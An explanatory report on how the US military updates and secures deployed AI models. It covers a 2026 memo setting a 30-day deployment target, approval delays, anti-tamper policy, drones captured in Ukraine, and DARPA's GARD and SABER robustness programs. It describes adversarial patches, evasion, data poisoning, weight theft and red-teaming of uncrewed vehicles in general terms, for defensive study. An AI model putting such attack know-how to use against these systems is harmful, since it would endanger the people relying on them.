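In a memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense has called itself since late 2025, set a target of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their public release. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department couldn't work with frontier models that were months or years old. He told its AI office to arrange with vendors to meet the target, and made meeting it a main criterion for future purchases.

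The target therefore suits general-purpose systems such as those on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving three million staff access to commercial models. The memo doesn't mention models embedded in weapons when it discusses the target. A mine detector that the Navy trains for its own drones has no public release, so the 30 days would have no start date. The target might well apply to a commercial frontier model inside a weapon. The memo also has a classified annex, which could contain other instructions.

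Other parts of the memo could affect weapons more directly. Hegseth wants program managers to buy AI systems with modular designs so they can replace components at the speed of commercial development. A new board can waive requirements not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to remove. The memo leaves unclear whether such waivers could shorten the tests and reviews under Directive 3000.09.

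Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The evidence doesn't support this as a general rule, because waiting for a full review is safer for some patches.

Courtney (2026), a US Navy lieutenant, explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* why even the 30-day target for commercial models will be hard to meet. Courtney found that getting permission to run new software on an Army, Navy or Air Force network routinely takes three to six months or longer. The Army may need one permission for its office network and another for equipment in the field. The services also don't have to accept each other's test results. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that predicts engine failures, Navy testers would evaluate the model from scratch.

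To speed up approvals, Courtney proposes matching the length of a model's review to its risk. Low-risk office tools such as chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours. If one service had already certified a model for maintenance or intelligence analysis, another could review it in 15 days. The most dangerous models, those for targeting and autonomous weapons, would still go through the full process with no fixed deadline, which seems right.

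For models already in service, Courtney recommends automatic monitoring for drift and a yearly update of the evidence that each model is trustworthy. Hegseth ordered monthly progress reports, but these concentrate on new projects, so a frozen model could gradually get worse without the reports showing it.

### Electronic-warfare reprogramming

Air forces had a similar updating problem long before they used neural networks. A radar warning receiver on a military aircraft compares the signals it picks up with a library of known radars, then shows the pilot what might be tracking the plane. The library goes out of date when an enemy builds a new radar or changes how an old one transmits. Updating it is part of what militaries call electronic-warfare reprogramming.

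US military doctrine divides updating equipment into four steps. Staff establish that a threat has changed, decide how to respond, create and test the update, and install it. The response can be new software or hardware, or just a new tactic for crews to use until the update is ready. The US Air Force classifies updates as routine, urgent or emergency, so that minor corrections don't delay the response to a dangerous new signal.

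This system works partly because engineers keep the threat data separate from the receiver's software, so they can replace the data without rewriting the software. AMMO similarly stopped tying model updates to hardware maintenance.

A threat library is much easier to check than a neural network, though. Each entry describes a radar by measurable properties such as its frequency and pulse timing, so an engineer who adds one can find similar entries and test whether the receiver confuses them. Engineers have no comparable way to list the pictures that retraining a network will affect. An approval process that is safe for emergency library updates could therefore be too quick for a new model.

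The work can be slow even with decades of practice. The Pentagon's test office reported in several annual reports that the laboratory that prepares threat data for the F-35 fighter lacked the equipment to respond quickly to new threats. A government that wants fast updates for AI models will also need to pay for test laboratories and keep their equipment up to date for as long as the models are in service.

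Militaries have also long kept some radar modes secret in peacetime to save them for war. A signal library can't contain a signal that nobody has recorded, just as a test collection can't contain an attack that its inventor has never used. In both cases, the defender may first see the new threat during a conflict and have to update equipment while the conflict continues.

### Captured drones in Ukraine

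The war in Ukraine shows how often equipment falls into enemy hands. Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. An earlier RUSI study found that small quadcopters survived an average of about three flights in the first months of the war. Many lost drones are too damaged to study or fall where nobody can reach them, but even a small share of 10,000 gives Russia many drones to examine.

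Both sides study the equipment they recover. In 2022, RUSI and Reuters reported that investigators had taken apart 27 Russian weapons and military systems in Ukraine and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, has examined Iranian-made drones there. Ukraine's military intelligence agency publishes lists of parts from captured equipment, and in 2025 it reported finding a small Nvidia AI computer in a Russian drone.

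These reports identify chips, radios and other components, but not a model's weights. An army that had copied an enemy's model would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A military should probably plan for its enemy to obtain working units within weeks of their first use.

Tactics also change quickly. As radio jamming became more effective, Russian units began flying drones controlled through long fiber-optic cables in 2024, and Ukrainian units had growing numbers of their own by early 2025. Both changes involved new hardware, which is usually harder to distribute than a model file.

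A drone that lasts three flights doesn't need 15 years of updates, because its owner can put a new model in the next batch. But if the maker reuses the same weights across batches, an enemy can keep learning about them from each wreck. Expensive equipment such as ships and aircraft has the opposite problem, because there are fewer units to capture but each may serve for decades.

### Anti-tamper rules and AI security guidance

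US policy has long required weapons programs to plan for the capture of their equipment. Engineers first identify critical program information, meaning technology or knowledge that would lose the military an important advantage if an enemy learned it. They then design anti-tamper protections for it where needed. The policy's aim is to "prevent or delay" exploitation, so a protection may eventually fail while long-lived equipment is still in use. A protection that holds for three years may be enough for a model that the military replaces every two years, but not for one that stays frozen for twenty.

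The weights of a target-recognition model seem an obvious candidate for such protection. How particular weapons protect them is generally secret, as it should be, so outsiders can't compare military protections with commercial ones such as Tesla's. The evidence on how well programs follow the policy is old. In 2004 and 2008, GAO reported that program managers had trouble deciding which technologies were critical and fitting the protections into their budgets and schedules.

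The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) covers theft, tampering and evasion with adversarial examples, and tells programs to manage the risk of reverse engineering. Before a model goes into use, it needs a cybersecurity assessment, and the computer that runs it needs an authorization. If technicians fix a serious flaw in that computer, developers have to retest in case the repair changed the model's behavior. If nobody can fix the flaw, the responsible official can refuse to authorize the system, or accept the risk and document why.

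This is mostly guidance that military organizations can adapt to their needs. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but the department recommends using it when those systems get updates, where feasible, and in their yearly security reviews. A frozen model with no planned updates may therefore get little more than the yearly review.

Congress has since asked for binding rules. The defense authorization act of December 18, 2025, gave the department 180 days to write a security policy for AI that addresses model theft and tampering, among other threats. It also requires a common framework for assessing AI models, which is due by June 2027, according to Courtney.

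Courtney's main security concern is that these rules are separate from the department's testing manual. The manual requires testers to check how a model performs on unfamiliar inputs, but neither it nor the new law requires a phase of simulated attacks in model testing. A model could therefore pass its operational tests and still be easy to fool deliberately. Courtney recommends requiring every program to test its models against evasion, theft and poisoned training data before they can proceed. The results would accompany the model, so another service considering it could see them.

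### GARD and SABER

DARPA has funded two programs on this problem. In 2019, it announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which aimed to develop defenses against broad classes of attack instead of individual attacks. GARD's researchers publicly released much of their work, including Armory, software for testing attacks and defenses under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. In 2024, a DARPA official said that the agency had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

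These tools help engineers compare defenses but don't certify any weapon. They need maintenance, like the other free testing tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied.

The newer program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test complete systems under realistic conditions. Most published attacks come from simulations or carefully controlled physical tests. Dust, movement and bad light on a battlefield could make an attack fail, but an enemy there can also combine several methods. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers haven't fully explored how such combinations could cause real harm.

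SABER will build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. AFCEA, a defense electronics association, reports that four months of planning will be followed by four exercises over nine months. The team will repeatedly test uncrewed ground vehicles and improve its methods between tests. It will also set baselines for measuring attackers and defenders, which would make it possible to tell whether a later model is more robust.

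BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May 2026, the software firm Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes work on ground and air systems. The two contracts total less than half of what the Navy agreed to pay Domino for one year.

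SABER doesn't appear to have published any results yet. If its red team finds a way to fool a vehicle in service, the department will have good reason to keep the details secret, at least until it has fixed every vehicle. Nobody outside the government can tell how much similar evidence is already classified. But secrecy probably doesn't fully explain the lack of public evidence. DARPA, which has access to classified work, writes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", and that the military still has only a limited ability to test deployed systems for these weaknesses.
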